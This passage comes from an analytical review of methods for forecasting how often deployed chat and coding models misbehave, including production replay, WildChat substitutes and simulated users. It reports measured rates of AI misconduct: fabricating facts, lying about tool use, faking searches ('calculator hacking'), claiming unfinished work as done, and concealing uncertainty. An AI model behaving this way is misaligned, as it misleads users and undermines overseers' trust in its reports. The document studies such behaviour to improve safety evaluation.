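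That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. Some behaviours are far more common than others, and these large differences carry over from one model to the next. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it remarked on being evaluated. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published replay forecasts correlate with the measured rates at about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

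The registered comparison used a different score. If a grader flags K of N production replies, a forecast p receives

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and the lower the score, the better the forecast. In words, a forecast does badly when it makes the observed count surprising. Replay had the better score than the previous-rate assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It had failed the same test with the March forecasts (p = 0.64) and with the improved April ones (p = 0.20), as Williams and colleagues report.

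Common behaviours weigh most in this score, and three of them largely decide the result. Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not predict, but it was badly wrong on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Excluding only fabricated facts would have given replay the better average. The registered data at first listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast based on the old rate look much worse than it was. With only 20 categories and a result this sensitive to one of them, the test does not show whether replay has an advantage.

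The researchers point out that replay had smaller errors than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. They attribute the difference to a fixed bias in their replays, which adds the most error where rates have changed little. But dividing the categories this way favours replay, because the old rate is always wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will be in that group. OpenAI replies that large changes matter most for a release decision. That is a good reason to want a method that catches them, but it doesn't tell a developer which forecasts to believe when deciding whether to release.

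Using the April forecasts, replay scored better than the fixed test in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the fixed-test forecasts. Correcting it helped the fixed test, and replay then scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They write that this final result should not count as confirmatory, even though the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

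The fixed test was also a poor predictor for non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with illegal acts that involve no direct physical violence. GPT-5.4 passed every one of the hard prompts in this category. From that score, the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4, barely below GPT-5.2's. OpenAI could learn from the perfect score that the known weaknesses in the test were gone, but very little about how often ordinary users would get such help.

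Replay's largest error was for calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast implied a rate about one-sixth of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was three times GPT-5.2's, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay setup and the live service, and they expect to be able to fix those differences.

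An earlier set of forecasts, published in OpenAI's March report on GPT-5.4 and based on replays run before release, did worse. In ten of the eleven categories of disallowed content, the production rate that Williams and colleagues later measured was higher than the forecast, although OpenAI had expected lower rates because the live service has further safeguards around the model. Sexual content, for example, had a measured rate of 110 per 100,000 against a forecast of 47. The March report also forecast lower rates than GPT-5.2's in eight categories, but the rate rose in six of those eight. The comparison is rough because the two documents may have filtered or graded the traffic differently. OpenAI used these forecasts mainly to check for very large increases, and no category's rate grew by more than about six times.

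### A test that read zero four times

The extremism prompts, which none of the four models failed, are the clearest case of a fixed test that misses a change. The category covers praise, propaganda, recruitment or other help for extremist causes.

Williams and colleagues publish rates but not counts. Multiplying each rate by the stated number of conversations gives rough counts.

| Model | Fixed test, unsafe | Production, per 100,000 | Conversations | Implied cases |
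|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.1 | about 200,000 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 2.0 | about 200,000 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.8 | about 200,000 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 4.6 | about 700,000 | 32 |

The first row's figure of 0.1 per 100,000 can't come from the 200,000 conversations listed, because a single case among them would be 0.5 per 100,000. It must come from a larger sample or a different way of counting. The paper describes the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 as 17.9-fold, but without the counts nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that is chance.

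Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the count fell from about four cases to about two. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about two-thirds of the time, so the data are consistent with no change.

The evidence for a rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is stronger. If the two models had the same true rate, we would expect about 8 of their 34 combined cases to fall in the smaller GPT-5.2 sample. Only 2 did, and a count that low would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence for a rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 is weaker, since a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 7% of the time. These calculations assume that each model's rate was constant, but rates varied considerably from week to week.

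So production probably did change at least once, with GPT-5.4, and the fixed test gave no sign of it. Replay is credited with the right direction all three times, but on equally thin evidence. The researchers add half a case to every count, and one to every sample size, so that they never have to divide by zero:

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of extremism rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. In a sample of 200,000 replies, that would be a difference of about one case. A single reply could therefore have produced the correct forecast, so the extremism result is weak evidence that replay predicts failure rates.

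The fixed test eventually produced some failures. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe replies to 7.5% of the extremism prompts. OpenAI says the declines in most categories were not statistically significant, but doesn't say whether this one was.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so an outside auditor needs a substitute. The obvious one is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Seegmiller and Preum also used. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the failure rates in these replies with those later measured in production.

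Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent production conversations. For a given behaviour and pair of models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which model was better 63.9% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, and the difference is statistically significant, but an auditor who relied on these forecasts would still choose the wrong model more than a third of the time.

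These results are better than one might expect from such old material. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post from OpenAI, reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at similar rates in the WildChat replays and in use.

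The post and the paper give different figures for what looks like the same experiment.

| | Paper | Companion post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | the same, plus GPT-5 and o3 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error on misalignment, grader reads reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, grader can't read reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the extra models. The post's list of categories also differs slightly, adding biological risk and leaving out sexual content involving minors and remarks about being evaluated. The comparison with and without reasoning matters because outside auditors normally can't see a model's chain of thought. Without it, they lose some accuracy but not most of it, on either set of figures. The loss was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because it is hard to tell from the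 answer alone that a model is concealing uncertainty.

The post also reports that forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.65, and that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. These numbers fit the paper's description of WildChat as an informative but substantially weaker substitute better than they fit the post's phrase "surprisingly accurate".

Predictions were least accurate for behaviours connected with tools and multi-step tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and claims of finished work, and report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average of 3.6× for misalignment, because the group contains six of the eight misalignment categories, which would have pulled the average far higher. They don't explain how they calculated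 the 37, and a few extreme ratios may account for most of it. It is still plausible that errors were larger for this group, because the models in the WildChat conversations had no tools.

It is also unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models. Its conversations were with older OpenAI models, so Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may suit OpenAI's newer models especially well. They ask other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

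### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding session is much harder to replay than a conversation about a recipe, because the model may read files, run programs and send requests over the network, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI tried to get round this by having a second language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave this second model access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

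They then showed another model, based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would be chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real ones, "just about" within the error bars in OpenAI's words.

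That is encouraging, but it tests the simulation and does not yet test a forecast. A judge may fail to tell the two kinds of session apart even though one contains more failures. The paper forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 in Codex but gives no measured rates for comparison. OpenAI has kept using the method anyway. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in replays of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

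### How far to trust the accuracy figures

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If a grader misses half of all real failures, it will probably do so in both the replayed and the live conversations, and the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true ones. The close agreement therefore shows only that replay predicts the rates OpenAI's graders will later measure. Williams and colleagues reply that they reused graders already validated for OpenAI's safety reports.

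Grading errors distort measured rates most when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would report 5 cases per 100,000 even if the model never failed, which is more than the measured rate of extremism for GPT-5.4.

Such grading errors occur. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's apparent 13.2% failure rate on the fixed test's hate prompts came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. OpenAI also suspects that stripping personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for another. That category counted most heavily against replay, so better grading might make replay look better or worse. In the same report, OpenAI calls its replay method "still experimental" and says that some of the estimates have significant biases.

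The forecasts and the measured outcomes also both come from the same filtered traffic, which excludes business accounts and API traffic. The results therefore don't show how well a forecast from ChatGPT conversations would hold for a company that builds its own product on one of OpenAI's models. The researchers limit their claim accordingly, and add that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

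Each replay regenerates only one reply. Everything before it comes from a conversation with the older model, so users never react to the new model and its mistakes cannot build on one another. Williams and colleagues report that further turns brought no improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Sheahan found that ChatGPT made eight consecutive offers to continue. In a replay testing for a fault like this, the one regenerated reply would follow seven written by a different model.

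Finally, OpenAI built the models, devised the method, wrote the graders and holds the data. In the study's favour, the researchers registered their tests publicly, reported that the main one failed, and corrected two errors that had each made replay look better than it was. They have not released the counts, so a reader can't settle even the extremism figures. OpenAI also still uses its fixed tests, and its August 2026 safety update on GPT-5.6 reported scores on the Challenging Prompts.

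## How do conversations from different generators differ from real ones and from each other?

OpenAI's replays start from conversations that real people wrote. A tester who has no such conversations, or who wants to see how a user reacts to a new model's reply, needs a model to write the user's side as well. The results then depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Several research teams compared the two in 2026 and found simulated users wordier, friendlier and more alike than real people, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure.

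### What makes up a generator

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 user simulators. They gave each one a goal taken from a real conversation and a signal for ending the conversation, and told it that people make typos, are lazy and reveal information bit by bit. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used nearly the same instructions with seven simulators. Each part of this setup narrows or biases the resulting conversations.

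Different models simulate users differently even when given the same instructions. When Liu and colleagues told models that people make typos, Gemma 3's messages had an error rate of 2.0 and GPT-5.2's had a rate of 9.9, compared with 9.2 for real users. Most simulators are models already trained to be helpful assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that this training narrows the range of users a model can play, and that base models, which haven't had it, are a better starting point. Mehri and colleagues compared a base model with an assistant-trained one on writing tasks, and the base model's distance from real users was about 9% smaller.

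A simulated user's goal and persona determine what it has to talk about. Liu and colleagues summarised each real task in under 20 words and left out personal details, so the simulator had to invent any it needed. They compared a generic persona, "a human user", with personas written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Users simulated by GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words per conversation with the generic persona and 2,102 with the specific one, while real users wrote 150. With the specific persona, their disclosure of personal information was also less like that of real users. But personas can help, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that a judge could nearly always spot a simulator without one, while conditioning on user embeddings (numerical representations of users) made the simulator harder to spot in all six settings tested.

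When a simulated conversation is built from a real one, it can carry over incidental features of the original. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, build a user profile from a real session and start the simulation with that user's actual first message. In one experiment, they deliberately turned the user's annoyance with the original assistant into a lasting trait, and the simulated user kept criticising a new assistant that had met every requirement.

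Sampling settings control how often a model picks less likely words. Raising the main one, temperature, adds variety but tends to make the text incoherent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to language models and found that individual models repeated themselves even with settings that strongly favoured variety.

A stopping rule limits how short or long a simulated conversation can be. With some differences in prompting, Liu and colleagues made their simulators continue to the fourth turn and cut every conversation off at the tenth, so no simulated user could give up after one bad answer. Zhou and colleagues allow up to 30 user turns, but in the harder of their two sets of real sessions, a tenth of users took about 65 turns or more.

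Filters remove output that the tester considers faulty. Liu and colleagues followed the advice of the developers of UserLM-8b, a model trained to write users' messages, and regenerated any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. Real users in their data averaged about 21 words per message, so the upper limit probably excluded many messages of ordinary length. The user's messages totalled 90 words on average in UserLM-8b's conversations, compared with 150 in the real ones.

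### Missing behaviours and invented ones

Mehri and colleagues distinguish two ways in which simulated users can differ from real ones. A simulator has low recall if it fails to show behaviours that real users show, for example if many real people issue curt orders and it never does. It has low precision if it shows behaviours that real users rarely show, such as thanking the assistant in every message when real people seldom do.

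Testers using a generator with low recall will miss any failure provoked only by user behaviour that the generator doesn't produce. Low precision fills the sample with situations that users seldom create, so the failures found there may be rare in use. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a tester may want low precision when the aim is to stress the assistant with rare or hostile users.

### Turning behaviour into a distance

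To quantify the difference, Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, the public collection used in OpenAI's replays. They gave each simulator the real users' goals and had it pursue them with the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

The same Qwen model then described each user's behaviour, real or simulated, on six facets:

- how the user makes requests
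- how the user responds to the assistant's answers
- what background the user gives, and when
- the style of the messages, including tone, length and politeness
- what each message does in the conversation, under a scheme called DAMSL
- the same under a simpler scheme, SGD, with labels such as "inform", "negate" and "thank"

The instructions told the model to leave out the subject, so that a request for a Python script and a request for a spreadsheet could receive the same description. An embedding model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups.

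Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)],

and it is large when common real behaviours are scarce in the simulation, which is low recall. The backward divergence swaps the two,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)],

and is large when the simulation is full of behaviours that are scarce among real users, which is low precision. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines them by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

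JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Suppose users fall into only two clusters, curt and chatty. Real users are 60% curt and 40% chatty, and a simulator's users are 10% curt and 90% chatty. With natural logarithms, the forward divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. The backward divergence is about 0.55. The average distribution is 35% curt and 65% chatty, which gives a JS divergence of about 0.15.

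If the simulator produced no curt users, the forward KL formula would divide by zero. Mehri and colleagues therefore smooth the shares, adding a little to every cluster, before they compute the KL figures. This seems to shrink those figures considerably. JS can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences when all three are computed on the same pair of distributions. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the reported KL values of .261 and .265 would limit JS to about .13, but the reported JS is .248. Each column can rank simulators, but KL values can't be compared directly with JS values. The JS figures are easier to interpret, since they run from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

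To check that the clusters made sense to people, the researchers showed 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

### How far the simulators were from real users

The table below lists some of the JS divergences from real users. The first row compares the real conversations with other real conversations that had similar goals.

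| Who wrote the user's messages | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained as a simulator) | .247 | .531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained as a simulator) | .349 | .411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | .613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .469 | .615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

The real users in the first row differ by about as much as chance alone would produce. Two samples of 5,000 conversations each, drawn from the same population and divided into 500 clusters, would have a divergence of roughly 499/20,000, or .025. The best simulator was nearly nine times as far from real users on coding, and about twenty times as far on writing. UserLM-8b was closest on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so it may have learned from the conversations in the test.

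Larger models weren't reliably closer to real users. Llama-3.1-8B came closer than Llama-3.3-70B on both tasks, and only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved consistently with size.

Mehri and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish real users from simulated ones, using embeddings of their descriptions. Its accuracy ranged from 90.9% for UserLM-8b on coding to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-2B on writing, compared with 50% for guessing.

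Much of that pattern is in style. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence was .126 for how users make requests, but .550 for how they write. The researchers examined the terms typical of the clusters that Gemini's users filled, missed or overfilled. Gemini reproduced users who reject a proposed solution or ask for an alternative. It missed terse, businesslike users who give orders, and overproduced enthusiasm, greetings, thanks and goodbyes. The SGD results are harder to interpret, because on that facet even two sets of real users differed by .321 on coding.

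Some of the measured gap may come from the use of different assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen, and people write differently depending on the answers they get. Comparing real users with each other doesn't correct for this, since both groups used ChatGPT. Mehri and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with a user population that probably leans towards software developers. The difference in assistants seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the simulators all talked to the same assistant and still ranged from .246 to .608 on coding.

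### The gap shrinks when one compares raw text

The researchers repeated the comparison without the behaviour descriptions, by embedding the conversations themselves. GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from .248 to .054. On writing it fell proportionally less, from .479 to .282.

The simulators' ranking on coding also changed when they were compared by raw text instead of behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the worst by behaviour but had one of the smallest raw-text gaps, at .043. UserLM-8b had the largest raw-text gap of all 24 simulators, at .170, although it ranked seventh by behaviour.

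Mehri and colleagues conclude that comparing raw text makes simulators look better than they are, because shared words and subjects raise the score. This is plausible, since every simulator received the real users' goals and the subjects therefore matched by design. But a tester may care about subjects, for instance when a model fails mainly on questions about medication, and would then need a measure that keeps them. The large gap is in behaviour as the six sets of instructions define it.

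The rankings stayed similar when the researchers changed the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters, with rank correlations between .80 and 1.00. All of those checks used the same descriptions of behaviour, so they don't show whether describing the behaviour differently would give similar rankings.

### Easier users

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more direct method. They selected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a second public collection, each with at least four turns on a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, including travel, finance and mental health. Their framework, realsim, compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal identity, knowledge, length, language and errors.

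For dimensions with categories, the researchers use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For feedback to the assistant, this distance was about 45 for GPT-4o-mini, between 25 and 28 for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, and 7 for UserLM-8b. Most of the prompted simulators gave far more praise than real people did. They also wrote more and, in most cases, made fewer mistakes. The figures for explicit criticism depend on a label that was tested on few cases. In the 90 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand to test the labelling model, the model applied that label only 15 times, with two or three errors.

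Real users mostly asked for facts or a piece of text, while simulated users often asked for analysis or advice on method. In conversations about job applications, real users told the chatbot to write or edit a CV, while users simulated by GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one. A model that invents work experience when it drafts a CV might therefore never do so in the simulated conversations.

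UserLM-8b came closest to real users on most of these measures, again with the advantage of having trained on WildChat. But its vocabulary was much less varied than theirs (a score of 21 against 59), while the prompted models' vocabulary was about twice as varied as real users'. It also didn't reproduce real users' tendency to express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when choosing brand names.

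*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the same tendency in customer-service conversations, where 29% of human turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

### Prompting against training

A tester could try to fix these faults by prompting the simulator to write less and be less polite. In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested how well prompting works for simulated users of a conversational search engine. With a default prompt, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the human reference. An automatic search for a better prompt cut the average to 11.0 words, but the share of polite messages rose from 21% to 39%, further from the human share of 12%.

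The researchers then trained classifiers to tell simulated messages from human ones and scored them by AUC. This is the probability that a classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Simulated user | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best prompt | 0.84–0.85 |
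| Prompt with real short messages as examples | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 0.45 |
| The same, after further training rounds | 0.42–0.50 |

The figure of 0.94 does not necessarily mean that the examples made matters worse, because the rows may not all come from the same classifier. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe 0.94 as the default's own value, and a second, stronger classifier did score the default at 0.94. Either way, the messages with examples were still easy to recognise, even though their average length was almost right.

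The researchers made the fine-tuned version by training a small Qwen model on human search messages. In further rounds, the model wrote several candidate messages, the classifier picked the most human-looking ones, and the model trained on those. The initial fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, since the AUC was already 0.45 before the extra rounds began. Fine-tuning also brought the AUC close to 0.5 for two other base models.

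A prompt can set the length of a message more easily than its purpose. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted messages into new requests, refinements, feedback and clarifications. The default simulator's mix differed from the human one by a total variation distance of 0.34–0.46, because it spent many turns clarifying and commenting as an assistant would. After fine-tuning, the distance was 0.07. The researchers also measured the word overlap between each query and a full statement of what the user needed. Prompting the simulator to write short messages did not keep them to the point. Their overlap was 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the default simulator, 0.51 for the fine-tuned one and 0.56 for humans.

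The evidence is narrower than the paper's phrase "real users" suggests. The human messages came from the organisers of a research competition, not from search engine logs, and the held-out test used 82 of their turns. The fine-tuned model also had a less varied vocabulary than the humans. When three people tried to pick out its conversations, they were right on only 4 to 11 of 30 trials. Someone guessing would score 4 or lower about once in 30,000 attempts, so at least one judge apparently saw a consistent difference and took the machine for the human. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead take the scores as a sign that nobody could tell the difference.

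Training can also make a simulator worse at staying on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that most fine-tuned simulators sounded much more natural than prompted assistants but generally covered less of what the user was supposed to ask for. Real conversations scored higher than the best simulator on both measures.

### Convincing one at a time

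A simulated conversation may look real on its own even when the whole batch does not. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports a blind test in which people read 64 transcripts, some from real users and some from versions of a simulator, and correctly judged whether a transcript was real or simulated 51.6% of the time. The test was small, with 16 transcripts of each kind. Even if readers couldn't tell real from simulated at all, that wouldn't show that the simulated users were varied, because a simulator that played the same believable, polite graduate student every time would also pass.

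Zhou and colleagues found that a set of simulated users can match real ones as a group even when individual simulated users pursue the wrong goal or ignore a requirement. They planted ten such faults in a simulator, including stopping early, changing the goal and approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six. A tester relying on a generator therefore has to check both the mix of users and whether each one follows the scenario.

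### Adding a second generator

Adding a second generator helps only if its gaps differ from the first one's, and often they don't. Mehri and colleagues compared every pair of the 24 simulators on both tasks. Of these 552 comparisons, 30% had a JS divergence below .10. Pairs from the same family were the most alike. UserLM-8b differed most from the others, with an average divergence of .41, followed by GPT-5.4 mini at .33.

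The researchers then mixed pairs by choosing at random which simulator would write each conversation.

| Mixture | Coding | Change | Writing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.4 | .226 | −.020 | .459 | −.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + UserLM-8b | .251 | +.005 | .401 | −.010 |
| gemma-4-31B + UserLM-8b | .270 | −.027 | .441 | +.030 |
| GPT-5.4 + GPT-5.4 mini | .291 | +.043 | .491 | +.012 |
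| gemma-4-31B + Claude Haiku 4.5 | .346 | +.049 | .572 | +.027 |

Each change is measured against the better member of the pair, and a minus sign means the mixture came closer to real users. In Mehri and colleagues' full results, five of the eight mixtures that include one of the two unusual simulators beat their better member on writing, four on coding, and only two on both. These results are more uneven than their description, in which they write that adding one of these simulators improves results on writing and stays competitive on coding.

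The case for mixing is stronger when the tester doesn't know which generator is closer to real users. As long as the clusters stay the same, the JS divergence between an even mixture and real users mathematically can't exceed the average of its two generators' divergences. All eleven mixtures in the study had a lower divergence than that average on both tasks. Mixing therefore gives some protection against picking the worse generator, but even the best mixtures were still far from real users, with divergences of .226 on coding and .401 on writing.

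Even generators from different companies may share gaps. *Artificial Hivemind* found that models of different sizes and families gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with whole phrases in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this proves. Any two answers to the same request resemble each other to some degree, and 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The critique also shows that better prompting increases variety. Both papers studied answers to requests, not simulated users, but the resemblances Mehri and colleagues measured also suggest that generators share gaps.

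A simulator given more information about real behaviour produces a wider range of behaviour, but still misses some of what real users do. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) extracts attributes of real users from conversations, samples new combinations and assigns them to simulated users. With this method, between 51% and 81% of the clusters of real behaviour in the same coding data contained at least one simulated user, depending on the simulator.

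Writing more conversations with the same generator adds few examples of behaviours it rarely produces. Suppose that 10% of real users give curt orders, but a generator produces such users in only 0.5% of its conversations. A random sample of 30 real conversations would have a 96% chance of including at least one curt user, while 30 conversations from the generator would have a 14% chance. Adding 30 from a second generator that produces curt users just as rarely would raise the chance to 26%. If the second generator instead produced them in 5% of its conversations, half the real rate, the chance would rise to 82%.

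## Does the choice of generator change the verdict on the assistant?

Differences between generators matter to a tester only if they change the verdict on the assistant. The tester may want to know how often the assistant fails (a rate), whether it fails more often than another assistant (a ranking), or whether it ever shows a certain behaviour (existence). A generator can distort one of these verdicts without affecting another.

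The weighted sum used earlier for failure rates explains why. For assistants A and B tested on the same source, the difference between their failure rates is

r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ [fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)].

If A fails more often than B in every kind of situation, A has the higher overall failure rate however the situations are weighted, though both rates may change a lot. If A is worse in some situations and better in others, changing the generator can reverse the order. For example, the invented assistant's new version fails less often than the old one in short exchanges but more often in long conversations, so which version does better overall depends on the mix the generator writes. One genuine failure is enough to show that a failure exists, however little weight its situation carries.

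This reasoning covers only the mix of situations and not differences within them, so experiments are needed as well.

### One assistant, many customers

Several of these experiments use τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The assistant has tools for changing the records of a shop or an airline, and a language model usually plays the customer. The assistant passes a task if the records end up correct and its replies contain the required information.

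In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its failure rate was more than a quarter lower with Sonnet 4.5 than with Sonnet 3.7 (24.1% against 33.0%). Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.5 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the gap. The researchers also can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training.

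*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* adds a human reference for all 165 τ-bench tasks, including the 50 airline tasks. The researchers recruited 451 people through a crowd-work site to play the customers, collected three conversations per task, and used GPT-5.2 as the assistant. They then replaced the people with 31 simulators and kept the assistant and tasks the same.

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. A tester who used that simulator would have reported a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%. The researchers say that simulators create an "easy mode" for the assistant, which fits what Liu and colleagues expected after finding that simulated users cause less friction. But with all four models specially trained to imitate people, the assistant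 succeeded less often than with real people. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions.

They describe four ways in which the simulated customers behaved differently:

- **Communication style.** Simulators were more uniformly polite. GPT-4o used a politeness marker in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.
- **Information.** Simulators gave more details early. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed just those, got an authentication error, and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three.
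- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate. UserLM-8b expressed it in only 3.0%, but sounded certain about ten times as often as people did.
- **Reaction to errors.** People were more likely to accuse or complain, while many simulators politely tried something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

The last comparison is the least secure because the researchers counted matching words and phrases in all of a customer's turns, without checking that the assistant had just made an error.

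### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers define the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

D1 to D4 are scores for the four kinds of behaviour. Each is an average over several measures, and if a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

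GPT-4o's politeness rate, for instance, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and human customers, with tasks grouped by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a questionnaire about the assistant match people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, has an index of 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people in the same way, the index was 92.7.

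A higher index does not reliably mean a more accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 simulators, yet its calibration error of 0.081 was the lowest of all and matched that of groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth with an error of 0.172. In the published scores, the rank correlation between human-like behaviour (the average of D1 to D4) and accurate success rates is only about 0.13. For a tester who wants a success rate, the calibration error is therefore a better guide than the overall index.

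A small prompting experiment had a similar result. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans, but the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### How solid is the human reference?

The participants were playing assigned roles. Unlike real customers, who know what they want, a crowd worker may overlook a line of the instructions and cause a failure that has little to do with the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues ran their own human study on 18 of the shop tasks and read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was responsible.

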